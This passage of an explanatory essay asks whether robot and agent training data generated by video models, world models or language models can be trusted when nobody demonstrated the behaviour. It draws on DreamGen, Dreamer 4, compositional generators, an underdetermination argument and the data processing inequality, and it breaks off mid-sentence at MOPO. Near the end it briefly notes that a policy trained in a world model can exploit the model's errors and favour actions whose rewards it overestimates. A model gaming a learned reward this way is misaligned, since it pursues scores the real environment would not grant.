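# Can generated trajectories of behavior never demonstrated be trusted as training data?

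## What a generated trajectory is and what can be wrong with it

A generated trajectory is a sequence of behavior produced by a model rather than recorded from a person or machine. Developers use these sequences to train robots, self-driving cars and software agents, either alongside recordings of real behavior or instead of them. How far they can rely on the data depends on which parts the model made up.

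A trajectory lists situations and actions in order. Ye, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Video Diffusion for Embodiment-Aware Robot Data Synthesis*, write it in essentially this form:

τ = (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (sₙ, aₙ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, and aₜ is the action taken at that step. For a robot, the situation is its camera frames and joint positions, and the action is its motor commands. For a software agent, the situation is the conversation and tool replies so far, and the action is the next tool call. The result of an action is the next situation, sₜ₊₁.

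A policy is the model being trained, which chooses an action in each situation. A demonstration is a trajectory that a competent performer carried out, often a person steering the robot by remote control. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's choices. Any set of recordings includes some situations and actions and misses others. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-driving, uses the term "coverage" for those that the data represent. Most of the dispute over generated data is about situations and actions outside that coverage.

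### Why builders want behavior nobody recorded

The plainest reason to generate trajectories is that every demonstration takes a person, a robot and the time to do the task, and returns diminish as demonstrations are added. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that even with more than 5,000 human demonstrations, the best specialized models put a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time. Generation requires substantial computing instead. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 graphics processors for 54 hours to generate 240,000 trajectories for one benchmark, but no one had to operate a robot for any of them.

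Other behavior is too dangerous or too rare to stage. A driving model needs experience of failure to improve on competent driving, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can gather that experience on public roads. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a generator that simulates events "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality," such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

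Demonstrations can also lack examples of recovery, especially when the demonstrator is skilled, because an expert who makes no mistakes never shows how to recover from one. The policy will still make small errors, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how each error moves the learner into a less familiar situation, where its next choice is worse. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits Dean Pomerleau with suggesting in 1988 that a policy must also learn to recover, and adds that nobody can collect demonstrations of every possible situation, even for modest problems. Hu and colleagues found recovery behavior in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large public collection of robot-arm recordings. They addressed this by having people take over from a robot about to fail and steer it back, so generated data are only one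 way to fill the gap.

### Executed, imagined and written trajectories

Generated trajectories differ in where their results come from. An executed trajectory is one that somebody ran in the world, in working software or in a simulator with programmed physical rules. For example, MimicGen, a system that Ye and colleagues use for comparison, cuts human demonstrations into segments, fits them to a new arrangement of objects, runs the new motion in a simulator and keeps it if the task succeeds. *PGDG* (2026) generates recoveries for two-armed robots from a single demonstration and applies physical validation to them. A simulator can also be wrong, especially about liquids and cloth, but its errors are in written rules that an engineer can inspect.

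In an imagined trajectory, a learned model called a world model predicts the results of actions. Running a policy step by step inside a world model produces an imagined rollout. Waymo's elephant is an example. The camera images and laser distance readings come from a network that Google DeepMind first trained on a large and varied set of videos, not from rules a programmer wrote for how an elephant crosses a road.

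A written trajectory is a transcript or story that a language model composes. Suppose a developer asks for an episode in which an office assistant has to free disk space, lists the files in a folder, finds payroll records and asks its user before deleting anything. No real folder exists, and the language model makes up the file listing, the assistant's caution and the user's grateful reply in a single pass.

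Ye and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of how much execution matters, using RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark with 24 tasks. A policy trained on 50 human demonstrations per task succeeded 22.5% of the time. Adding 300 new motions per task, executed in the simulator, raised that to 33.3%. When they kept the same arm motions but had a video model fill in the objects and surroundings, success reached 30.7%, so about three quarters of the gain remained without execution. The executed data did better on doors (54.0% against 41.5%) but worse on pressing buttons (51.3% against 68.7%). The motions stayed close to what people had demonstrated, so the result may not carry over to data that stray further.

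### How far from the recordings

The generated trajectories that depart least from the recordings combine known moves in new ways. In their real-robot tests, Ye and colleagues shifted the key points of a recorded motion by up to 10 centimeters and varied the movement around them. The resulting trajectory is new as a whole, but each part closely resembles something the robot has already done.

A larger step is a new behavior under familiar dynamics (the rules by which a situation changes after an action). For example, a robot might have to slide a computer mouse across a desk when its recordings only show things being picked up and put down. Nobody demonstrated sliding, but the recordings already show the effects of grip, friction and weight on small solid objects.

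The largest step is to a situation whose dynamics nobody observed. If every recorded drive was on dry or merely wet roads, the recordings do not show how braking affects stopping distance in half a meter of floodwater.

How a case is classified depends on whose observations count. Recordings of a robot moving solid objects contain no water, but video generators also train on internet footage, which includes many videos of people pouring drinks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the open internet as the only source of physical data that scales to the necessary diversity, and argues that everyday video implicitly encodes facts such as the rigidity of solids and the persistence of hidden objects. Waymo makes a similar case for its generator. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate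 driving scenarios*, the company sees models trained only on a firm's own drives as limited to that firm's direct experience.

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, dispute how much can be learned from footage. Mass, friction and viscosity often leave no visible trace, so the same observations can fit several physical systems that behave differently once somebody acts on them. The two camps would therefore disagree even about how novel the behavior is when a robot learns to pour.

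### Four claims about one pour

Anyone who trains a policy on a generated trajectory accepts four claims about it:

1. This situation can occur.
2. The agent takes this action in it.
3. This result follows.
4. This behavior is good, or at least safe.

A real recording shows that the situation can occur, what the agent did and what happened next. The demonstrator's skill is the reason to believe that the behavior was good. A generated trajectory can be wrong on any of these four points even if it is right on the other three.

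The example of the pouring robot comes from Jang and colleagues. They fine-tuned a video generator on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot, all of which showed it picking and placing objects. Given a photograph of a scene and a written instruction, the generator produced videos of the same robot performing tasks it had never performed, including pouring water.

The opening frame is a photograph, so the starting situation can occur. Every later frame is generated, and the policy learns to act in the situation it shows. In *RoboProbe* (2026), Yang, Ni and colleagues had people label 761 generated videos of robots doing tasks that included pouring. Parts of the robot that should be rigid bent or stretched in 56% to 92% of the videos, depending on which of five generators made them. Learning to act with a forearm that has grown by a few centimeters may only waste training, but misplaced objects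 are worse. Ye and colleagues show a case in which their generator, when it lacked the robot's full planned motion, put a bowl in a plausible spot that was not where the arm would later pour out apple slices. Each frame was possible on its own, but the planned motion could not have landed the slices in the bowl. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns of policies that train on "attractive but unreachable futures."

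The action is a separate problem because a video contains no motor commands. Jang and colleagues inferred them with an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes two frames and predicts the commands that lead from one to the other. They trained this network on the same pick-and-place recordings, which included no pouring. If it infers a wrist angle that is ten degrees short, the policy learns to pair a picture of a filling glass with a command that would leave the glass empty. When the team replayed inferred commands in a simulator, they found that the generated videos were usually a bigger problem than the commands.

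It is easiest to doubt that the result follows from the action when a clip shows liquid. *PhyGround* (2026) collects generated clips in which liquid loses mass, breaks into gaps or appears from nowhere, and *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes drinks that flow into a cup without changing the level in it. The grip can also be wrong, before any liquid moves. Annotators working with Yang and colleagues saw objects move without plausible contact in 20% to 81% of videos, again depending on the generator. In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 video models with a scoring model they had trained on human ratings. Contact was one of the two weakest areas for all 13, along with support and motion, and even the three best models passed only 83% to 86% of the time on each.

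These rates depend on more than the generator. Both groups tested Wan2.2 5B, an open video generator. In one study, about 80% of its videos had implausible contact. In the other, which used different tasks and judges, it passed the contact check 56% of the time.

*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested generated videos without relying on judges. It converted the motion in the videos into robot commands and ran them in a physics simulator, on 101 tasks. The best of eight models succeeded 16.5% of the time. Real recordings of the same tasks, put through the same conversion, succeeded 60.4% of the time, so the conversion explains many failures but far from all of them. Phantom grasps, in which an object moves although the gripper isn't really holding it, were among the most common faults. Ratings of physical plausibility had essentially no correlation with success (r = −0.03).

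A generated pour can also look right but have the wrong timing for the liquid in the jug. Thorpe and colleagues simulated the same pour with a water-like and a honey-like liquid and found that the thicker one needs a longer tilt to deliver the same half glass. If a photograph of a jug does not show which liquid is inside, even a generator with perfect physics could only produce one of the possible pours, and the policy would learn timing that suits the liquid in that pour.

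The remaining claim is that the behavior is good. Thorpe and colleagues define a successful pour as one in which the volume received is within a tolerance ε of a target V* and the volume spilled is at most δ. None of these three numbers is in τ, so somebody has to supply them. Imitation learning lets builders skip this step, because a policy copies whatever is in its training set. *Robotic Video World Models* notes that generated data serve as "expert demonstrations" in robot learning, although no expert took part. A video can satisfy the instruction to pour water and still show bad behavior, such as filling a glass to the brim next to an open laptop. If the generator lets spilled water vanish from the picture, a person reviewing the video for safety will approve a pour that would have spilled water in reality.

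Scoring the trained robot does not remove the difficulty. In tests by Jang and colleagues, the robot's score on the pouring task rose from 40 to 55 with generated data, but picking up the bottle alone earned half marks. Over ten trials, a score of 55 could mean anywhere from one to five completed pours, and a score of 40 is possible with none. The scoring also does not account for spills.

### Three positions

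Supporters of trusting generated trajectories argue that generators have knowledge the demonstrations lack, learned from very large collections of video and text, so their output can be correct even for behavior nobody recorded. They judge the data by its results, citing robots that perform new tasks after training on generated data alone.

The argument for caution is that no one can tell from recorded data what would happen in situations the data don't cover, however convincing a generated trajectory looks there. On this view, builders should either generate trajectories close to the recordings and distrust the rest, or widen the coverage with new experience, as Qu and colleagues do by staging crashes in a simulator.

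The argument for checking is that builders should keep only the trajectories that pass an outside test, whether or not generators are reliable in general. Such a test, or verifier, is an independent check only if its mistakes do not come from the same data or model as the generator's.

Experiments can address several of the questions that divide these positions. Does a world model predict correctly where no one has acted, or does it hallucinate dynamics, producing plausible results that the real environment would not? Do its errors grow as each prediction feeds the next, and does a policy learn to exploit them? Can a language model stand in for the software an agent acts on? Do models lose quality or variety when they are repeatedly trained on model output? The claim that a behavior is good raises harder questions. Can anything other than the generator confirm that a generated physical action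 is safe? Do written examples of good conduct make a language model behave well in situations the examples never described?

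## The case for trust: generators bring knowledge the demonstrations lack

Supporters of generated training data argue that the generator may have learned behavior that the demonstrations lack, and that training on its trajectories can pass this knowledge to the policy. A robot's demonstrations may cover one kind of task in one room, while the video model that generates its extra training data has already learned from internet footage of people pouring drinks, opening laptops and ironing shirts. The same reasoning applies to a language model that has learned from code, manuals and error logs and then writes a transcript of an agent using software.

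On this view, the lack of a demonstration is a weak reason to distrust a generated trajectory. The robot's own recordings only need to supply what internet video lacks, namely how this robot looks and moves.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, give a formula that makes this division of labor precise. Simplified, it is:

p(o, a | o₀, c) = p(o | o₀, c) × p(a | o)

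Here o₀ is the first camera frame, c is the instruction, o is the frames that follow and a is the motor commands. The term p(o | o₀, c) predicts what the camera will see, and internet video can improve that prediction. The term p(a | o) infers motor commands from the frames. Ordinary internet video doesn't include motor commands, so this term has to be learned from robot data. But it should depend little on the task, because the commands that raise an arm by ten centimeters are much the same whether the hand holds a cup or an iron.

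### DreamGen's four steps

DreamGen, the source of the pouring robot in the previous section, is a direct test of this argument. Jang and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, built it in four steps:

1. They took WAN2.1, an open video generator, and fine-tuned it on the humanoid robot's 2,884 pick-and-place recordings, all from one lab. They trained only a small set of added weights, so that the model would forget less of what it had learned from internet video.
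2. They gave the model a photograph of a scene and a written instruction, and it generated a video of the robot carrying out the instruction.
3. They recovered the commands with the inverse dynamics model, which predicted a run of commands from two frames, then slid forward one step and repeated. The team gave it neither the instruction nor the robot's joint readings, because they wanted it to learn only how the robot moves.
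4. They trained a policy, GR00T N1, to produce those commands from the images and the instruction. Generated videos contain no joint readings, so they filled that input with zeros.

The team tested 14 behaviors that were not in the recordings, using 50 generated trajectories and no demonstrations for each. GR00T N1 averaged 11.2% when trained only on the pick-and-place recordings and 43.2% when trained only on the generated trajectories. The team also tested 13 tasks, some pick-and-place and some new behaviors, in ten settings outside the lab, where the average rose from 0% to 28.5%.

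The averages hide a wide spread. These are seven of the 14 behaviors in the familiar lab:

| Behavior | Pick-and-place recordings only | Generated trajectories only | What earned full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flowers | 50% | 95% | Pouring from the bottle |
| Hit keyboard | 0% | 90% | Pressing it |
| Use vacuum | 0% | 55% | Making a sweeping motion |
| Open laptop | 0% | 45% | Opening it |
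| Iron shirt | 0% | 20% | Pressing the iron on the shirt |
| Light candle | 10% | 15% | Bringing the lighter to the candle |
| Close lunchbox | 0% | 10% | Closing it |

The robot did best on behaviors that require little precision or resemble what it could already do. Watering flowers requires picking up a bottle, which the robot had learned from the recordings, and then tilting it. The robot rarely managed to close a lunchbox, which requires lining up the lid and pressing it down.

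### What the scores measure

Most of the 14 behaviors earned half marks for an intermediate step such as grasping the object, so 43.2% is not a success rate. Under the scoring rules, the robot must have completed between 25 and 55 of the 140 trials (ten per behavior), or 18% to 39%. The policy without generated data can have completed at most 14. Partial credit therefore inflates the score but can't account for the gain. The definition of success is a more serious problem for some behaviors, because a robot could earn full marks for lighting a candle without producing a flame, or for vacuuming without picking up any dirt. Those scores show that the robot learned the motion, but not whether it learned to get the result.

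The photographs also limit the claim, because the generator never had to create a plausible starting situation. A person arranged each real scene, moved the target object around and took the picture that started each video, which is much less work than steering a robot through the task. This limitation matters most for the new settings. The policy that scored 28.5% had trained on videos that began with photographs of those settings, while the one that scored 0% had trained only on images of the lab. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the rooms, which a few photographs could provide without any knowledge of physics.

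There is evidence that the inverse dynamics model can usefully label unfamiliar tasks, although this looks like the least reliable step, since the model learned from pick-and-place recordings and then had to label videos of ironing and vacuuming. Jang and colleagues used the same model, without retraining it, to label generated videos of hammering, wiping, folding and stacking. Adding those videos to a small set of real demonstrations raised GR00T N1's average on the four tasks from 37% to 46%. This fits the idea that inferring commands from images depends more on the arm than on the task. But a different policy, Diffusion Policy, fell from 35% to 15% on hammering when it trained on the same mixture. Force is also hard to infer from two frames, because an iron resting on a shirt looks almost the same as one pressed into it.

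The hammering, wiping, folding and stacking tests also allow a rough comparison of generated data with real demonstrations. GR00T N1 averaged 46% when trained on 300 generated trajectories and 10 real demonstrations per task (25 for folding). It averaged 69% when trained on 100 real demonstrations and no generated data.

Results were similar in RoboCasa, the simulated kitchen. Across its 24 tasks, a policy trained only on generated data, about 10,000 trajectories per task, succeeded 20.6% of the time. Policies trained on the benchmark's own trajectories, which were executed in the simulator, succeeded 17.4% of the time with 30 trajectories per task and 32.1% with 100. So 10,000 generated trajectories were as useful as somewhere between 30 and 100 executed ones. They were more useful as a supplement, raising success from 49.6% to 57.6% when added to 300 executed trajectories per task.

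The kitchen result provides little evidence about new behavior, because the video model had already trained on 1,200 human demonstrations from the same benchmark. Even that familiarity with the benchmark was not enough for good results across tasks. The policy trained only on generated data closed drawers 82% of the time but averaged under 5% success on the eight pick-and-place tasks.

### How much comes from pretraining

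DreamGen's results support the argument more strongly if the useful knowledge came from the video generators rather than the robot recordings. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned four generators on the same 100 humanoid recordings and had each generate behaviors the recordings did not contain. Human judges found that the generated robot carried out the instruction in about 15%, 21%, 68% and 75% of the videos, depending on the generator. Because all four had the same robot data, the differences must come from the generators themselves, whether from their pretraining footage, size or design. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise concludes from DreamGen that stronger video models can produce experience that helps policies generalize.

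Several members of the DreamGen team later built DreamZero, the system for which Ye and colleagues wrote the formula above. One large model, built on a pretrained video generator, predicts the coming frames and the motor commands together. The robot executes the commands, and the system doesn't produce training data. The team trained it on about 500 hours of varied robot recordings and tested it on ten tasks that weren't in the recordings, such as untying shoelaces and ironing.

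DreamZero made 39.5% of the possible progress on these tasks. Rival policies built on models of still images and text, with the same robot data and similar computing, made less than 1%. Rivals that had also trained on thousands of hours of other robot data reached 16.3%. The designs differ in more than their pretraining, so the whole gap can't be attributed to video, but a gap that large is hard to explain if video teaches nothing about movement. In a separate test, adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot, with no motor commands, produced a relative improvement of more than 42% on unseen tasks.

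On a second robot and 20 tasks with verbs missing from its training data, DreamZero again scored higher on progress than on success. It made 49% of the possible progress but completed 22.5% of trials. Most of its failures began in the predicted video, and the robot then closely followed the mistaken plan. DreamZero also has an advantage over a data generator, because it replaces its predicted frames with real camera frames after each short burst of movement. DreamGen's generator has to produce the video of a whole task without such updates.

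Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining more cleanly, because most of the video generators they tested had no robot-specific training. SeedDance 2.0 did best of the eight. Its videos, once converted into robot commands, completed 16.5% of tasks and scored 43.9% with partial credit. Two general-purpose generators completed 21.4% of the tasks that involved several objects. Cosmos Policy, which NVIDIA had trained on robot data, completed at most 2.4% of those tasks, although it did best on single-object tasks. Only one of the eight models completed any tasks with several stages, such as opening a drawer and then taking something out, and it succeeded 6.2% of the time.

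Fine-tuning one generator, Wan 2.2, on simulated robot episodes from the same family of tasks made its videos look more like real robot footage, and human judges rated the robot's body as more stable. But its success rate rose only from 4.4% to 4.9% at best. This matters for DreamGen, which starts with the same kind of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a generator what the robot looks like, its knowledge of physics has to come from pretraining, and the best score with pretraining alone was still well below the 60.4% that real recordings achieved through the same conversion.

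The two teams disagree about whether ratings can identify a good generator. Jang and colleagues rated their video models on following instructions and obeying physics, and found that models with higher combined scores produced better training data. Zhao and colleagues found no relation between ratings of physical plausibility and success in the simulator. Both findings can be right if instruction following explains the first. In that case, a developer could use such ratings to reject generators that don't follow instructions, but not to tell which ones model physics correctly.

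### A successor without human demonstrations

In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow DreamGen's method but without a person steering the robot. They rebuild each scene in a physics simulator, where a script performs the task 100 to 150 times, and fine-tune a video model and an inverse dynamics model on those runs. An image generator produces most of the starting frames, which DreamGen's team had to photograph, and about 65% of the generated images are usable. They then replay each generated trajectory in the simulator and keep it only if the task succeeds.

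The tests covered seven real tasks, including sweeping up trash and slicing a sausage, with 50 training trajectories per task. A pretrained robot policy called π0.5 averaged 9% after training directly on simulator runs, 55% after training on the generated data, and 64% after training on human demonstrations. The jump from 9% to 55% is good evidence that pretrained image and video models contribute something a simulator lacks.

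That contribution was probably more about appearance than physics. The simulated robot had already performed all seven tasks, so the video model only had to show known behaviors in a realistic scene. It still made mistakes. In one example, it showed a successful grasp even though the gripper was in the wrong place. When half of the training trajectories had failed the replay, the policy's average fell from 55% to 24%.

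The generated data had a clear advantage when the surroundings changed. With unfamiliar lighting, tablecloths and backgrounds, the policy trained on human demonstrations dropped to 16%, while the one trained on generated data reached 49%. The comparison is a little unfair because the team had deliberately varied these features only in the generated data, but being able to add such variation easily is one of the main reasons to generate data.

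### New combinations of known parts

A more modest argument for trust is that if a generator has learned the parts of a task separately, it may be able to combine them correctly in ways no recording shows. This argument does not depend on internet video.

In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated benchmark where each task combines a robot arm, an object, an obstacle and an objective. For example, the arm might have to push a plate with no obstacle, or put a box on a shelf with a wall in the way. With one arm and four options for each of the other parts, there are 64 tasks. The team trained a generator on expert data for 14 of them and used it to generate data for the other 50.

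The generator produces numbers instead of video. Each item has the form (s, a, r, s′, d): a situation, an action, the reward, the next situation and a marker for whether the episode has ended. The generator has a separate encoder for each part of a task, such as the plate or the wall, and a shared network that learns how the parts affect one another. It can therefore use what it learns about plates in one task in every other task with a plate.

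After four rounds of generating data and retraining the generator, policies trained on its output succeeded 55% of the time on 32 held-out tasks, up 22 percentage points from the start. The policies never trained on real data from those tasks, but the simulator did supply information about them. The team added a task's generated data to the next round only if a policy trained on it met a threshold in the simulator, initially 80% and later 70%.

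Generation alone added little before that filtering began. In the first round, policies trained on the generated data did about as well as a policy with the same part-by-part design trained directly on the 14 recorded tasks. A generator of the same general type that did not separate the parts did worst. The ability to recombine parts therefore came mainly from the design, which requires a developer to know where one part ends and another begins. This is easy in a benchmark built from a fixed set of parts but harder in a real setting such as a kitchen.

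In *RoboDream*, Ye, Xue and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to video, extending their earlier work on generating scenes around recorded arm motions. They warn that systems that generate the robot along with the scene, as DreamGen does, can distort its body or show movements it can't make. Their generator instead starts from a rendering of a real robot motion, a picture of a background and a picture of the objects, and fills in the interaction. It can then show a motion recorded in one lab taking place in another room with a different cup.

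The robot's movement is real in this approach, but its effect on the objects may not be. One version has an operator steer the robot through a task in empty air and adds the objects afterward. This saves the time people spend resetting the scene between demonstrations, but the gripper never touches anything, so the recording contains no evidence that the grip would have held.

Accurate physics alone doesn't solve the problem of new tasks either. *Beyond Human Demonstrations* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to produce smoother, more skillful trajectories, executed in a simulator. A policy trained on them averaged 81.9% success on the tasks they covered, compared with 76.6% for one trained on human demonstrations. On 30 unseen tasks, the figures were 2.1% and 1.5%, and combining both kinds of data raised success only to 5.2%.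 Supporters of pretrained generators can fairly argue that a simulator provides knowledge only for tasks somebody has built, so knowledge of other tasks has to come from another source.

### Practice inside a learned game

The generators described so far produce examples for a policy to copy. A world model can also serve as a practice environment, in which the policy tries actions and learns from the predicted results. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) used one to train an agent called Dreamer 4 to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier Dreamer agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had found diamonds by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded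 human play, without playing the game itself.

The team first trained a world model to predict the next frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. They then trained it to predict which actions players would take and which rewards would follow. Events in the recordings, such as obtaining an item, served as the rewards. Finally, the policy practiced inside the world model. It started from a recorded moment and chose actions, and the world model predicted the results. Training made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, while a penalty kept the policy close to a copy that only imitated the players.

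The team then ran the finished agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model of images and text, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. After practicing in the world model, the agent also outperformed the team's own imitation policy, most of all at the harder milestones. Since these results come from the real game, the imagined practice must have been accurate enough for the agent to learn skills that work there.

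OpenAI used an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions in 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, then trained VPT, an older agent, to imitate them. VPT rarely got further than making sticks. A plain imitation policy that Hafner and colleagues trained on the players' recorded actions did better with about a hundredth of the data. Their policy had a more modern design, so inferred actions may not be the main reason VPT did worse, but having far more of them did not make up for the lack of recorded actions.

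Dreamer 4's behavior was new only in a limited sense. It practiced sequences of actions that no player had recorded, but the game was familiar, the rewards were drawn from the recordings, and a penalty discouraged it from straying too far from what players do. A person playing inside the world model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but the model kept track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed without cause.

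Hafner and colleagues also ran the most controlled test of whether knowledge from video carries over to actions nobody recorded. Minecraft has an ordinary world of forests and oceans, and two others, the Nether and the End, with different landscapes, blocks and items. The team trained a world model on video from all three but included the players' actions only for the ordinary world. They then gave it actions in the Nether and the End and measured how closely its predictions matched real footage. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, it scored 76% on one measure of image similarity and 80% on another. The model had applied what it learned about the controls in the ordinary world to worlds where its training data had only video. But when the team left out the Nether footage as well, its predictions there were poor.

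## The case for caution: data cannot settle what happens outside it

Dreamer 4's world model predicted the Nether poorly when Hafner and colleagues removed all footage of it from its training data. Advocates of caution argue from results like this that recordings constrain a model's predictions only in the situations they cover. In other situations, the predictions depend on things like the network's design, other training data or luck, and a wrong prediction can look as convincing as a right one.

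### The door nobody opened

Philosophers call the underlying problem underdetermination: the same evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well. A very small example is enough to show it.

A delivery robot works in a corridor of five floor tiles. It starts on tile 1, its charger is at tile 5, and there is a closed door beside tile 3. At each step it can move left, move right or open the door. Its builders have recorded 1,000 trips, and the robot never opened the door. The corridor could be in either of two buildings, which differ only in what is behind the door. In building A, the door leads to a room with a better charger. In building B, it leads to a staircase, and a robot that goes through it falls.

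1. Every recorded trip is equally likely in both buildings, because it involves only tiles and moves on which they agree.
2. A builder in A and a builder in B could therefore have exactly the same 1,000 recordings.
3. If both train the same kind of generator on those recordings in the same way, they get the same generator.
4. When they ask it for a trip through the door, it produces the same trajectories for both of them.
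5. The door leads to different places, so those trajectories are wrong in at least one building.

Generating a mix of both outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a fraction q of the generated trips through the door end at a charger and the rest end in a fall. Then 1 − q of those trips are wrong in building A, and q are wrong in building B. These fractions add up to 1, so at least half of the trips are wrong in at least one building.

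More recordings don't help while the door stays shut. Bayes' rule shows why, with D standing for the recordings:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The fraction in the first bracket is 1, whether D contains a thousand trips or a million. Someone who thought building A twice as likely as building B before seeing the recordings should still think so afterward.

The generator could still be right about the actual building. If the robot is in A and the generator always shows a charger, every trajectory is correct. But that correctness doesn't come from the recordings, and the builders can't use them to check whether the trajectories are correct.

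Real systems have the same problem when the missing fact is harder to see than a door. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent must know to act safely. For example, a robot that has only carried a jug slowly has learned nothing about how the contents slosh when the jug moves quickly.

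Sometimes developers know that the dynamics differ and have a few recordings that show how. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, study two environments with the same situations, actions and rewards but different dynamics. They have many recordings from the source environment and few from the target, where the policy will have to work. A generator trained only on the source keeps the source's dynamics, so they steer it with the target recordings. The part of their method that corrects the dynamics multiplies the probability of each generated step by

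p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a)

If a result has a probability of 0.6 in the target and 0.2 in the source, the correction triples its weight. The team estimates this ratio with two classifiers trained to tell the environments apart. One receives the situation, action and result, and the other receives only the situation and action, so the difference between their outputs isolates the effect of the result. The team reports that training on the corrected trajectories improves policies.

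The correction works because the target recordings add new evidence, so it can't help with situations they don't cover. If neither set of recordings includes an open door, the classifiers' outputs for open doors are guesses too. The formula also can't restore a result that the source generator never produces, because that result has a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any ratio gives zero.

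### Why nearness helps

Recordings alone cannot establish what happens outside them, so trusting a generator even slightly beyond them requires an assumption, usually that small changes in an action have small effects. Suppose a recorded push of 10 newtons slid a box 20 centimeters, and each extra newton changes the distance by at most 3 centimeters. A push of 11 newtons must then move the box between 17 and 23 centimeters, but a push of 20 newtons could move it as far as 50 centimeters or not at all.

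This reasoning supports the rule of staying close to the data, but it also shows where the rule can fail. The limit of 3 centimeters per newton is an assumption. If the edge of the desk is 22 centimeters away, a push of 11 newtons could put the box on the floor. Contact, tipping and breaking all produce sudden changes of this kind, and they are common in robot work. Nearness also has to be measured by physical effects rather than pixels. A new tablecloth changes thousands of pixels and usually has no effect on the physics, while moving a glass one centimeter closer to the edge changes few pixels and may greatly affect what happens.

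### Can a model's output contain new evidence?

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, made a related argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that information about the world has to come from outside a system, and that synthetic experience the system creates for itself "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world."

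Information theory has an exact version, the data processing inequality. Let W be the fact in question, D everything that went into the generator, and G its output. If W can affect G only through D, then

I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(W; D) is the amount of information that D carries about W. If the two buildings are equally likely, learning which one is real would take one bit. The recordings supply zero bits, so a million trajectories generated from them also supply zero.

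Training on generated trajectories is risky because the policy learns from them as if they had been observed. If 7,000 of 10,000 generated trips through the door end at a charger, the policy learns that 70% just as it would a measured frequency, although nobody has ever observed the door open.

Supporters of generated data have three replies, and each answers a different part of the case.

One reply is that pretraining provides further evidence. This answers the underdetermination argument when critics apply it only to the robot's own recordings. A video generator may have trained on footage of thousands of office doors, most of which led to rooms, and that is a good reason to favor building A. In Bayes' rule, this footage changes the builders' starting odds. But the argument applies again to the larger collection, since two possible worlds can both match all of the internet's video and still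 differ about this door. Pretraining gives the builders a reasonable bet that the unseen case is typical, which suits ordinary doors better than rare hazards. If one door in a thousand opens onto a staircase, a generator that shows a staircase once in a thousand trips is calibrated, but a robot that trusts it will still fall in building B.

Another reply is that computation can draw out what the data already imply. This leaves the door as uncertain as before, but it means generated data can be useful even if the information argument is right. The rules of chess determine the result of every move, yet someone who has only memorized them plays badly. That person improves with practice, even though practice adds no facts about chess that the rules don't already imply. The inequality limits what an ideal reasoner could learn from D, and a policy with limited training is far from ideal. If some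 recordings in the corridor run from tile 1 to tile 3 and others from tile 3 to tile 5, a generated trip along the whole corridor would be new, useful and fully supported by the data.

Levine accepts this reply. He told Patel that synthetic experience lets a system rehearse and consider what would have happened if it had acted differently. He also described a laundry-folding robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts and, to its builders' surprise, threw the extra one back in the bin. Another robot stood a tipped-over shopping bag upright, which the team had not asked anyone to demonstrate. He attributes such behavior to models combining things they have learned separately. But these robots were acting in the real world, where physics determined the results. The model had to produce a new action, but it did not have to predict correctly how the shirt would land.

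The remaining reply is that a verifier adds evidence. If someone runs a generated trip in the real building, the result depends on what is behind the door, so W now affects the data without going through the generator. A plain pass or fail carries at most one bit per trajectory, which is enough to settle the question about the door but much less than a full recording contains. The reply works only if the verifier is an independent check. Wang and colleagues warn that the predicting and evaluating parts of a system can fail together when they share data and representations.

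*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, comes close to combining these points. It describes simulation and synthetic data as ways to expand coverage that provide only partial information and whose value depends partly on whether anyone can check the outcomes.

### Charging a price for uncertainty

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have worked on this problem for years. They train a policy to earn rewards using only a fixed set of recordings, with no further trials. If the policy practices in a world model, its training searches for actions with high predicted reward. Wang and colleagues note that this search can favor actions whose rewards the model overestimates.

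MOPO, a method that Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes uncertain actions less attractive by changing the reward:

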